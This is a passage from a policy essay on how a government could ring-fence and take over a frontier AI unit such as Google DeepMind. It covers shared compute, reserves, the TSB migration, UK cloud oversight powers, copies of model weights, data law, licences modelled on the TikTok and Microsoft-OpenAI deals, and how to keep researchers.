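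A service company preserves the pool, but its ownership becomes a problem at takeover. If the parent keeps the shares, the state's new unit depends on a company that the parent controls. If the state takes them, it also takes the chips that run the parent's search engine, which the ring-fence was supposed to leave alone. One solution is to give the service company an independent board and divide the capacity in advance. In the example, the unit might be guaranteed 45,000 chips and the parent 55,000, with either free to lend what it wasn't using. If relations broke down after a takeover, the lending would stop, and each would run short at its peaks but still have more chips than it uses on average.

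The people who run the fleet must also work for the service company in practice. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects group companies that provide critical services to employ their own responsible staff and pay the main part of their salaries. These companies shouldn't depend on senior staff with significant duties elsewhere in the group.

A unit that moved to an outside cloud would depend on another powerful supplier instead of its parent. The move would be especially awkward for Google's unit because its software is written for TPUs. It would have to adapt that software to other chips or find a cloud company that offered TPUs, and the obvious one is Google Cloud. The chips it left behind would not be wasted if the parent could use them or rent them out.

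### Cash for the service company

A service company with only two customers would be in trouble if one of them stopped paying during a dispute over a takeover. The UK's operational continuity rules guard against this by requiring a reserve worth one sixth of annual fixed overheads, down from half under an earlier policy. For a service company with annual overheads of $18 billion, an invented figure, the calculation is:

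$18 billion ÷ 6 = $3 billion

This assumes that all $18 billion is fixed and relates to critical services, and that services to both customers count. The UK rule covers only services to the regulated firm, so if that were the AI unit and it accounted for 40% of the overheads, the minimum would be $1.2 billion. A legislature that also wanted to keep the parent's search engine running would have reason to require the full $3 billion.

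The reserve could last much longer than two months, because much of a compute company's overheads would be depreciation, which spreads the price of chips over their useful life and isn't a monthly cash payment. If depreciation were $12 billion of the $18 billion, cash costs would be $500 million a month and the reserve would cover six months. The reserve wouldn't pay for the next generation of chips, so a longer takeover would need another source of money.

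In a group with a ring-fenced bank, the service company may hold the reserve itself, keep it inside the ring-fence, or keep it with a third party outside the group. The regulator regards depositing it with the rest of the group as an unacceptable risk. DeepMind Technologies Limited places its cash in a pool that its group manages, so it would have to change this practice under such a rule.

### TSB's move off Lloyds' systems

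TSB, a British retail bank, shows how a separation can go wrong even when the former parent cooperates. Lloyds Banking Group had to sell part of its branch network after the state rescued it in the financial crisis, and it launched TSB as a separate bank in 2013. TSB had its own licence, but it still ran on Lloyds' computers under a transitional services agreement, even after the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Lloyds agreed to contribute £450 million towards a move to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, built and operated.

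TSB planned the move for November 2017 but postponed it. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, it transferred most of its customer records and services in a single step. The records transferred successfully, but the new platform immediately began to fail. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and some could see other people's accounts. The bank didn't return to normal until December 2018. In December 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, found that the initial problems had affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers.

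TSB estimated the cost of the failure at £330 million in 2018, including an allowance for compensation. About 80,000 customers switched to other banks that year. TSB eventually paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA fined it £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £18.9 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

A 2019 review that TSB's board commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May concluded that the platform wasn't ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS wasn't ready to run it. Tests under heavy use had covered only one of the platform's two data centres. TSB had therefore left a supplier that could run its systems for one that had not yet shown it could. Staying with Lloyds for longer would have kept TSB dependent on a former parent, but its customers could have used their accounts.

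An AI unit could avoid some of TSB's difficulties. A bank needs one authoritative record of each balance, so it can't easily let two systems accept payments from the same account. An AI developer can run identical copies of a model on the old and new systems and shift customers' requests a few percent at a time. It can also pause a training run, save a checkpoint and resume elsewhere, if the new chips and software are compatible. But TSB had three years under Sabadell, a willing supplier and the freedom to postpone, and a government that seized an AI unit in a crisis might have none of these advantages.

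The law should therefore require groups to separate their systems in stages before any takeover, and to keep the old systems available until the new ones have handled a full load. A regulator could then test the separation with two drills. In the first, the parent's engineers would lose access to the unit's systems for a week while the unit trained and served its models. In the second, the parent would run its products without the unit's help. Groups would object to the disruption, with some reason, but a failed drill in a quiet week would do less damage than a failed system migration like TSB's.

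### Discovery Loop's dependence on Google

Discovery Loop is legally much more independent than a ring-fenced AI unit would be, yet it began with Google's compute. Jeff Dean, who had been chief scientist of Google DeepMind, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google. It is a public benefit corporation that aims to build AI for problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested, but Dean didn't disclose how much each investor contributed.

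Discovery Loop has written much of its own infrastructure, including a distributed file system and a scheduler. According to Dean, this gives it "complete control" over when and where its experiments run. But the company would depend on Google for computing power. Sundar Pichai told staff in August that Google would be a "founding investor and Cloud partner", and GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* reported that Google would supply computing power for at least the first year. Unless the contract prevents it, Google could stop Discovery Loop's experiments by withholding that computing power.

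Google may not want to interfere with a company it has invested in, and the contract may well forbid it, but the terms aren't public. A regulator assessing such a company would want to know how much notice Google must give before it ends the supply, whether the customer can renew, and how quickly another cloud provider could take over. Discovery Loop could presumably switch providers when the first period ends, which an AI unit inside Alphabet can't do today.

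The speed of the software work is more encouraging. Dean wrote that the team organised its system around this custom infrastructure "within the first several days" after launch. If that is right, a unit might replace some of its parent's tools faster than the cost of its data centres would suggest. But Dean and Ghemawat had spent decades building such systems at Google, and they were starting from scratch with a team that had grown to only 43 people by December. Google DeepMind would have to disentangle models that customers already use. Dean's account comes from a post that announces new funding and invites job applications, and no outsider has tested it.

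### UK powers over cloud companies

The United Kingdom has begun to regulate companies that supply computing to banks. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it.

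The Treasury named the first four in its July 2026 press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*: Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The designations took effect on 13 July. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee the companies jointly.

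The regulators can make rules for a designated company, demand information from it and from other members of its group, commission expert reports and open investigations. They can enter premises with a warrant. They can also direct the company to do or stop doing something if this appears necessary or expedient for one of their objectives. They can make a direction take effect immediately if they reasonably consider that necessary, and the company can challenge the direction before a tribunal.

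If a company breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly, attach conditions to its services or ban it from supplying financial firms. They may impose conditions or a ban only if doing so won't threaten financial stability. Banning a cloud company that several large banks depend on would often threaten it, so the regulators would probably have to rely on directions.

The critical third parties provisions give no express power to acquire a cloud company or appoint its managers. The Treasury states that oversight covers only the systemic services a company provides to the financial sector, which excludes most of what an AI unit does with its chips. A regulator might be able to direct Google Cloud EMEA Limited to keep a Gemini service available to banks, but it would have a much weaker case for ordering the company to supply chips for training the next Gemini model. If another Google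 company controlled those chips, the order would also be addressed to a company that couldn't supply them.

The power of direction could still serve as a model for AI legislation. A law could let a regulator order a parent, a service company or an outside cloud provider to keep supplying a separated unit at the agreed price, with immediate effect and a right of appeal afterwards. It would have to name every group company that controlled the necessary machines. The law could also copy the UK rule that protects companies from damages claims when they follow a direction to reduce a threat to the financial system. Without similar protection, a parent that prioritised the unit's jobs on a regulator's orders might have to compensate the cloud customers whose work it delayed.

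## Separating model weights, data and intellectual property

Model weights are computer files that can be copied, unlike bank deposits, which are debts that one particular company owes to its customers. If a state took over a ring-fenced bank, it would take the deposits too, and the rest of the group could not keep a second set. An illustrative model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes, and a network link carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 27 minutes. The AI unit might never notice, because it would still have the original.

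A state that takes over the unit therefore gains the capability without necessarily depriving the parent of it. This may not matter to a government that wants a reliable military supplier, but one that wants to contain a dangerous model will achieve little until it also deals with the other copies of the model and with the data and know-how the parent could use to train a replacement.

### Where the copies are

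Most copies of the model weights sit on the servers that run the group's products. Each data centre that handles users' requests needs a full copy, and product teams may have their own adapted versions for search, email or coding.

Some of the parent's other models may be derivatives that contain none of the original weights. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model released in 2024, by distilling the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. An inspector who searched the group's servers for files matching the larger model would miss the smaller one, so the law would have to define derivatives by how a developer made them.

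Customers also hold copies of the model weights. Google lets some of them run Gemini in their own data centres, puts a small version on phones, and publishes the weights of its related Gemma models for anyone to download. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Gemini. A state could perhaps recall the copies customers run under contract, but nobody can recall weights the public has downloaded.

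Backups of model weights are easy to overlook. A parent company with a recent checkpoint from an unfinished training run and enough chips could finish the run itself. Employees also remember which methods worked and which failed, so a team that has built a model once can usually build a similar one for less money.

A regulator could require a register of every authorised copy of the model weights, showing where it is, who can read it and which model it came from. The register would list only the copies the company found. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Requiring a sworn statement deters lying, but a company could still unknowingly leave out a copy that everyone has forgotten.

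Whoever controls the machines that hold the weights decides who can copy them. The unit can also limit how much data leaves those machines, because a model's answers are far smaller than the model. If a site can send out only 40 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all of that capacity would need 50 days to remove a 2-terabyte file. The limit protects the unit's own sites, but not the copies that the parent is allowed to keep. A parent would struggle to hide an unauthorised copy used in a product with a billion users, since many engineers would know about it, but a small research team could hide one much more easily.

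### What the parent may keep

Suppose the unit released Model A in March and has nearly finished training Model B when a state takes over the unit in October. The ring-fencing law could have let the parent keep no weights, only those of Model A, or those of both models.

If the parent keeps no weights, its products send each request to the unit's servers, and the parent pays for the answers. The state then controls both models from the first day, apart from customers' copies. But it also controls every product feature that relies on them, and a fault at the unit would also disrupt the parent's search engine. The parent could pass the separability test only by keeping an older model or another supplier ready. Under this rule, the parent also sends users' search terms and emails to a company that a government may one day run.

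If the parent may keep the weights of released models, it can run Model A on its own servers and its products survive the takeover, but only the state has Model B. The parent's models would fall behind unless it bought newer ones or trained its own, so the rule only gives its products time to adjust. The rule works well if Model B is the dangerous one. If officials decide that Model A is dangerous, they need the power to recall it, and the parent's products need a fallback.

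The law would have to define "released". A model that ten chosen customers are testing probably shouldn't count, because the unit may be testing it to find out whether it is safe. The parent should also receive the finished version, with its safety training, rather than the raw pretrained model, because the raw model is a better starting point for building something new. The unit could encrypt the weights so that they can be used only on chips that decrypt them internally. The parent's engineers could then run the model without being able to read the weights, though this protection depends on the security of the chips and on who holds the keys.

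If the parent keeps everything under licence, the takeover barely affects its products, and it can finish Model B by itself. The state acquires a second copy of the capability and a staff to run it, but does not contain the capability.

Letting the parent keep released weights, subject to recall, looks like the best default, because it protects the parent's users in most cases and leaves the newest model inside the ring-fenced unit. If testing revealed a dangerous ability in a model, a regulator could switch that model to the no-weights rule, but it would need to do so before the unit delivered the weights, because they are much easier to withhold than to recover.

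### Data from the parent's services

An AI unit inside a conglomerate can draw on material that an independent developer would have to buy or do without. Google's unit can use YouTube videos, conversations from the Gemini app, and pages from the group's web crawler. It needs some of this data to train models and some to test them on realistic requests. An assistant that answers questions about a user's email also needs to read the email when the user asks.

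Copyright licences can limit what passes between the group and the ring-fenced unit, even when no personal data is involved. A publisher or video-maker may have licensed its work to the parent and its "affiliates", which usually means companies under common control. The unit would stop being an affiliate when a state acquired its shares. The group would have to find and renegotiate these contracts in advance, or a statute would have to extend them to the unit.

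The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. The GDPR has no general exemption for companies in the same group, so moving an internal division into a separate subsidiary turns an internal flow of data into a disclosure from one company to another. If the subsidiary handles the data only on the parent's instructions, the two companies can set out those instructions in a contract. If it uses the data to train its own models, it needs its own legal ground, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's.

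The parent must also respect the purpose for which it collected the data. Someone who let YouTube record their viewing history to get better recommendations didn't necessarily expect another company to train a model on it. The GDPR allows reuse for a compatible purpose and lists factors to weigh, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the likely effect on the person. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive categories.

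The EU's Digital Markets Act also restricts how large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" by the European Commission, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, use personal data. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from a listed service, such as Google Search, with data from its other services, or uses that data in a service it provides separately. The Act treats companies under common control as one gatekeeper, so a ring-fenced subsidiary would remain bound by these rules.

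After a takeover, the unit would no longer belong to the gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to keep sending it data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair terms, so a separated unit could use that right only if it ran a search engine. The Act doesn't apply in the UK, where the competition regulator can impose its own rules on designated firms.

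#### When the new owner is a state

State ownership can change the legal grounds on which a unit may process personal data. Under the GDPR, a public authority cannot rely on legitimate interests when it performs its official tasks, and normally needs a basis in legislation. UK data protection law uses the Freedom of Information Act's definition of a public authority, which includes companies wholly owned by the Crown. If the British government bought all the unit's shares and gave it a public task, the unit could lose the legal ground on which it had been training models. The unit would not become a public authority in this way if the government appointed a manager but left the shares with the parent. The takeover statute should therefore provide a legal basis for processing the data the unit still needs and specify what that data may not be used for.

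EU law makes it harder for a foreign government that takes over an AI unit to obtain Europeans' personal data. The GDPR restricts transfers of such data outside the EU, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending it to the United States, partly because of American surveillance powers. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, unless another of the regulation's grounds permits the transfer. A US order that put Google's AI unit under government control would therefore not by itself entitle the unit to Europeans' search histories.

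The weights may themselves contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract information about individuals from it. Regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. If it isn't, sending its weights to another company is a transfer of personal data.

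A transfer of shares avoids part of this problem because the company that holds the weights and training data remains the same legal person under a new owner. In a transfer of assets, a new company receives the data and must justify holding it. This is a practical reason to put the unit's lawful data into the unit's own company years before anyone needs to take the unit over. The group should also keep live personal data with the parent, which is simpler if the parent runs its own copy of a released model.

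### Patents, code and know-how

Google LLC holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and has not tried to stop other developers from using it. A newly separated unit would still want a licence, since a parent that opposed the takeover might be less tolerant.

US law lets the federal government and its contractors use a patented invention without the owner's permission, though the owner can claim compensation. The UK has a similar power called Crown use. These powers would cover a model that the unit ran for the armed forces, but probably not the same model sold to commercial customers, so a unit that kept those customers would need a licence to serve them.

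Copyright protects the code, and it normally belongs to the company that employs the programmers. Google keeps most of its software in one shared repository, and a training program can rely on many libraries that other teams wrote. If another company in the group employed those teams, the unit could have the files on its machines but no right to change them. The simplest arrangement is to give each side a complete copy of the shared code on the day of separation, with the right to modify it. The copies would then diverge, and each side would have to fix security flaws in its own copy.

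It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because an automated process sets the numbers and copyright usually requires a human author. Developers rely more on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods, records of failed experiments and the mixture of training data can all qualify. After a separation, the parent and the unit would know many of the same secrets. If either published one, both would lose trade secret protection for it, so each has an interest in the other's security.

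A patent or copyright licence only gives permission to use something. The unit would also need working knowledge of background technology, meaning technology the parent owned before the separation or developed outside the unit. One example is the compiler, which translates a model's program into instructions for a particular chip. Google publishes some of this software, including the widely used framework JAX, but it doesn't publish the designs of its TPU chips. A unit that trained on TPUs would need the compiler's source code, the documents that explain how the chip behaves, and engineers who understood both. It would need the chip designs only if it wanted another company to manufacture the chips.

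### Licences in both directions

The table lists proposed terms that the parent and the unit could agree on when the ring-fence begins. A regulator would approve the terms and hold a copy.

| Term | From the parent to the unit | From the unit to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| What the licence covers | Patents, shared code, compilers, chip documents, and data that the parent may lawfully share | Weights of released models, the code that runs them, and the unit's patents |
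| Permitted uses | Train and sell models; let contractors and other cloud suppliers use the technology for the unit | Run and adapt models in the parent's own products, within a limit on further training and distillation |
| Exclusivity | None | None |
| Length | Permanent for patents and code already in use; a fixed period for updates and support | A fixed period for each model, subject to recall |
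| Change of control | Continues after a takeover, at the same price | Continues after a takeover, unless the state recalls a model on grounds in the statute |
| Price | A published formula, with an arbitrator if the two disagree | The same |
| Security | The unit protects the parent's code and chip documents | The parent logs every copy, admits inspectors and reports leaks |
| Failure to perform | An outside agent releases the source code to the unit | The parent may use a substitute and recover the extra cost |

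The unit most needs its licences to survive a change of control. Commercial licences often let the technology's owner cancel if a competitor or a government acquires the licensee, and such a clause would give the parent a veto over the takeover. Leaving out the clause may not be enough, because US courts generally presume that the holder of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence can't transfer it without the owner's consent. A share transfer usually leaves the licence with the same company, but an asset transfer doesn't. The statute should therefore state that the licences continue in both cases.

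The outside agent protects the unit if the parent stops cooperating. Software customers already use this arrangement, which is called escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier fails to maintain the product. The parent would have to deposit each new version, and the unit's engineers should occasionally build the software from the deposited files to check that nothing is missing.

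A recall clause also has to cover models that the parent has built from the licensed one, or the parent could train a slightly different version and keep that. But a clause that covered everything the original had ever influenced might shut down harmless spam filters. A workable clause might cover any model that started from the licensed weights, and any distilled model that testing shows still has the ability that caused the recall.

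### TikTok's US joint venture

The United States has already forced a parent company to separate from a business that depended on its algorithm. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, developed the recommendation algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's US operations. The US Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) explains that the president had to determine that the sale ruled out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

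The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. Silver Lake's launch announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, sets out the new company's structure. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi-backed fund MGX each hold 15%, ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the law's 20% limit, and other investors hold the rest. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of seven board seats. The joint venture stores US users' data in Oracle's cloud, reviews the app's source code and decides which content to remove. It also promises to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US data. TikTok's global business, through its own US companies, still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and keeps the US app compatible with the app used elsewhere.

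ByteDance kept TikTok's algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Caixin Global (2025) linked this arrangement to China's restrictions on exporting technology. A foreign government's export rules can therefore limit what a parent company can transfer, even if it agrees to a sale. Fortune (2026) noted that the deal closely resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, and that ByteDance would continue to earn significant revenue from the venture.

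The Justice Department took a generous view of what retraining achieves when it considered whether federal employees could use the app on government devices. An earlier law prohibited this for apps that ByteDance had "developed or provided". The department concluded that ByteDance had not developed the current version, because the joint venture was revising the app's most important component. The opinion takes its facts from a letter by the joint venture's own general counsel, which also stated that ByteDance's outside systems and staff could not directly retrieve data from the secured US environment.

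That reasoning would open a large gap in a ring-fence if it were applied to AI. A parent could take the unit's weights, train them a little further on its own data, and claim the result as its own model. The Justice Department was interpreting one statute about phones and laptops, so its view doesn't bind the drafters of an AI law. But they should define a derivative explicitly enough to rule the argument out.

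In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former employee dispute that the joint venture is separate from ByteDance. They allege that the two share machine-learning models, internal software, and legal and personnel staff. They claim that the venture's data scientists need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of US user data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance. They also point out that Apple's and Google's app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as the app's publisher. All three have a financial interest in the case, and the government told the court that it would seek dismissal. Kommersant's *The Information* reported that TikTok would also face questions from Congress at a public session of a House committee on 15 December 2026, after withdrawing from a similar session in August.

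The petition also quotes TikTok's arguments to the same court in 2024, when it was trying to overturn the law. TikTok said a new team of engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it. It had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the claim fits the joint venture's continued use of a licence. A company can have a copy of an algorithm and still depend for years on the people who wrote it.

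ByteDance, TikTok's former parent, kept the developers, while the separated company got the product and its users. A takeover of an AI unit would do the reverse, leaving the parent with the products and a licence. The joint venture is therefore most like Google Search if a state took over Google DeepMind. It has its own copy and can presumably keep the present version running if ByteDance stops cooperating, but it is much less certain that it could keep improving that version for long without ByteDance.

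### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, so it isn't OpenAI's parent. But it has built many products on OpenAI's models, and its licence resembles the one a ring-fenced unit would give its parent.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describes a clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work as well as people can. The clause gave both companies a reason to argue about a threshold that nobody had defined precisely.

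In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a more detailed settlement. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. The research category included models meant only for internal use. The weights and architecture of other models, and the code to run them, stayed under the longer licence. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, compute thresholds would apply to the resulting models. The distinction between products and internal research is close to the released-weights rule, which suggests that two well-advised companies can put such a rule in a contract.

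Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI may now sell through any cloud provider, although its products will normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of technical progress. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. The Decoder reported that the amendment removed the AGI clause. Microsoft's announcement does not mention research methods, so it is unclear what rights Microsoft now has to them.

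A fixed date is easier to enforce than a clause about AGI, so a ring-fence could also use dates. But a fixed date means that Microsoft's rights continue until then, however capable the models become. A state that wanted to contain OpenAI's next model would need a recall power that does not depend on the contract.

Microsoft's old exclusivity with OpenAI shows how a licence can let one company obstruct another. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft had considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over their $50 billion cloud agreement. A parent with similar exclusive rights over its AI unit could block the unit from moving to another cloud supplier. The unit would then fail the separability test even if it had its own chips and staff.

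Microsoft has also prepared to rely less on OpenAI. During the crisis over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that the company had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue if OpenAI disappeared. In June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft was building its own frontier models and was free to compete with OpenAI directly. A parent with a broad licence and enough researchers could also build its own models after a takeover. Microsoft's April statement doesn't mention a government takeover of OpenAI. Unless the contract's unpublished terms or a new statute provided otherwise, Microsoft would presumably keep its copies and the right to use them until 2032.

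## Separating and keeping the staff

A statute can transfer an AI unit's shares, extend its licences and order its old parent to keep supplying chips, but it can't easily make researchers work there. UK law forbids courts from ordering employees to work, and US courts won't enforce employment contracts that way either. A legislature could go further in an emergency, as Britain did when it restricted resignations from essential jobs during the Second World War. But even if the law made researchers stay, managers couldn't tell whether those who wanted to leave were offering their best ideas.

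Few people could replace those who left. *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that only a small number of engineers have extensive experience of building large general-purpose models. They learned much of what they know through practice and never wrote it down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, writes that no laboratory has a fixed recipe for a leading model. Researchers often have to guess why an experiment worked, and a government that seized their files would not acquire that judgement.

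### Who belongs to the unit

DeepMind Technologies Limited has no employees, so a state that took it over would not become anyone's employer. A ring-fencing law should therefore require the unit to employ its staff directly, years before any takeover.

Under a simple rule, anyone who spent more than half of the past year on work inside the boundary would move to the unit. An engineer who spends three days a week on pretraining and two on search ranking would move, and the parent could buy the other two days under a contract. But this rule could miss a compiler specialist who helps the unit only one day a week but may be the only person who can fix a certain fault. The unit should therefore also keep a list of people it couldn't quickly replace, and the parent should need the unit's consent to reassign any of them.

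Groups and their staff may well dispute these lists. Some of DeepMind's London staff sought union recognition in May 2026. Nolan reports that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the UK's conciliation service, and that the two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union should represent.

Dual roles are harder to separate because they help a group coordinate its work. A source told Reuters that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who holds posts in both Google DeepMind and the wider group, had worked more directly than Demis Hassabis on collaborations with Google Cloud, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. If he gave up the group post, someone else would have to do that work across the ring-fence. The law could ban dual roles for directors, senior managers and anyone with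 administrator access to the model weights, much as US telecoms rules once required separate employees. Other staff could go on secondment for up to six months, but would have to return to their own employer if a takeover began.

Support staff should join the unit if it couldn't operate without them or if they control access to its systems. These staff include the engineers who run its training clusters and the security team that guards its weights. The unit also needs its own lawyers, because the parent's lawyers couldn't advise it on a takeover that the parent opposed. A service company could handle payroll and property for both the unit and the parent.

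### Whether staff move with the business

If the unit already employs its staff, transferring its shares leaves their contracts in place in both the UK and the United States. The law is more complicated when a group first moves a division into a subsidiary, or when a state takes assets instead of shares.

In the UK, the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006, or TUPE, apply when a business or a distinct part of one moves to a new employer. Staff assigned to it move automatically, keeping their existing terms and length of service. An employee may object to the move, which ends their contract but doesn't normally count as a dismissal, so they get no redundancy pay. If the transfer would make working conditions substantially worse, the employee can instead resign and claim to have been dismissed.

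A hostile parent could exploit the right to object by inviting the unit's best researchers to object and then rehiring them on new contracts. A takeover law could bar the parent from recruiting the unit's staff for a year while leaving them free to work elsewhere. The ban would also have to apply to start-ups that the parent funds, such as Discovery Loop. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Google would continue to collaborate with Discovery Loop's founders on research infrastructure.

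The United States has no general equivalent of TUPE. Nearly all private employment there is "at will", which means either side can end it at any time, without notice, for any lawful reason. A state that took the unit's assets would have to offer each employee a new job, and each could refuse.

The law also differs on non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a period after they leave. California voids most of them, with exceptions such as when someone sells a business. Since 2024, its ban has also covered contracts signed in other states. A researcher in Mountain View can therefore resign and join a competitor the next day, although trade secret law still forbids them to take confidential files.

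UK courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. DeepMind reportedly uses such clauses. According to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the clauses were expected to keep the Nobel laureate John Jumper from starting at Anthropic until 2027, though he announced his move in June 2026.

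These clauses would be of limited use to a state, because they can delay a researcher's work for a rival but can't make the researcher work for the unit. They may also be unenforceable when staff object to a transfer. In 2007 the High Court refused to let a new employer enforce restrictions against employees who had validly objected to moving, because their contracts had never passed to that employer.

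### Replacing pay in the parent's shares

Large technology companies pay senior researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Researchers who resign lose their unvested shares. Under many share plans, staff also lose them if their employer leaves the group, so a takeover could remove one of the main financial reasons to stay.

TUPE offers some protection when it applies. In 2023 Scotland's highest civil court held that an employee who had been in his old employer's share plan was entitled to a substantially equivalent plan from his new employer. A state-owned unit might have no shares to offer, so it would have to pay cash or create notional shares tied to an independent valuation of the unit. A ring-fenced unit could adopt either method before a takeover. This would also give its managers less reason to favour the parent in a dispute over chips or prices.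 Its directors should hold none of the parent's shares.

As an illustration, suppose that the unit has 1,500 key staff, each with $2 million of unvested parent shares, and the state replaces these with cash over two years:

1,500 × $2 million = $3 billion

That is $1.5 billion a year. If 30% of the 1,500 staff leave anyway, 1,050 remain, and the cost depends on when the other 450 leave and whether the state has already paid them.

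| What happens | Total paid | Cost for each person who stays two years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | $3 billion | $2 million |
| 30% leave before the first payment | $2.1 billion | $2 million |
| 30% leave after a year, with half their money | $2.55 billion | $2.43 million |
| The state pays everyone in advance and 30% leave | $3 billion | $2.86 million |

Paying in instalments is therefore better than paying in advance, but some of the money would go to people who would have stayed without it. Suppose half the staff, or 750 people, would have stayed anyway. In the third case, the payments would then keep 300 more people, at a cost of $8.5 million each. A government couldn't know beforehand how many would stay without payment. It would also need to make a new offer before the two years ended, or many people might leave as soon as the last payment arrived.

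The parent would save money if it no longer had to deliver $3 billion of promised shares. The law could make it honour those awards or deduct their value from the compensation it receives for the takeover.

Even a large payment may not keep someone for long. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of the start-up Character.AI and bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer and some colleagues, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). Shazeer left again less than two years later.

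### Clearances and visas

Military work inside the unit would require security clearances, which the United States generally grants only to its own citizens. UK vetting normally requires several years of residence. If a government demanded a clearance from everyone on the day of a takeover, it could exclude some of the people it most needed. It could instead limit the requirement to staff on classified projects and start vetting them while the ring-fence was being set up. jhallard warns that clearances can split a workforce and make it harder for colleagues to share what they know.

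Many foreign engineers in the US hold H-1B visas, which tie them to a sponsoring employer. A company that takes over the sponsor's business and obligations can usually keep these workers without filing new petitions. In the UK, a company whose ownership changes generally needs a new sponsor licence and must apply for it within 20 working days. The takeover statute could extend existing permissions automatically.

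A government could also lose staff who were willing to stay if it absorbed the unit into a ministry instead of keeping it as a company. Most US federal civil service jobs are closed to foreigners, and the UK civil service generally excludes many nationalities, including Americans. jhallard suggests that a government could use visas to pressure researchers to stay, but a researcher who stayed only to avoid deportation would have a strong reason to look for work in another country.

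### The departures of 2026

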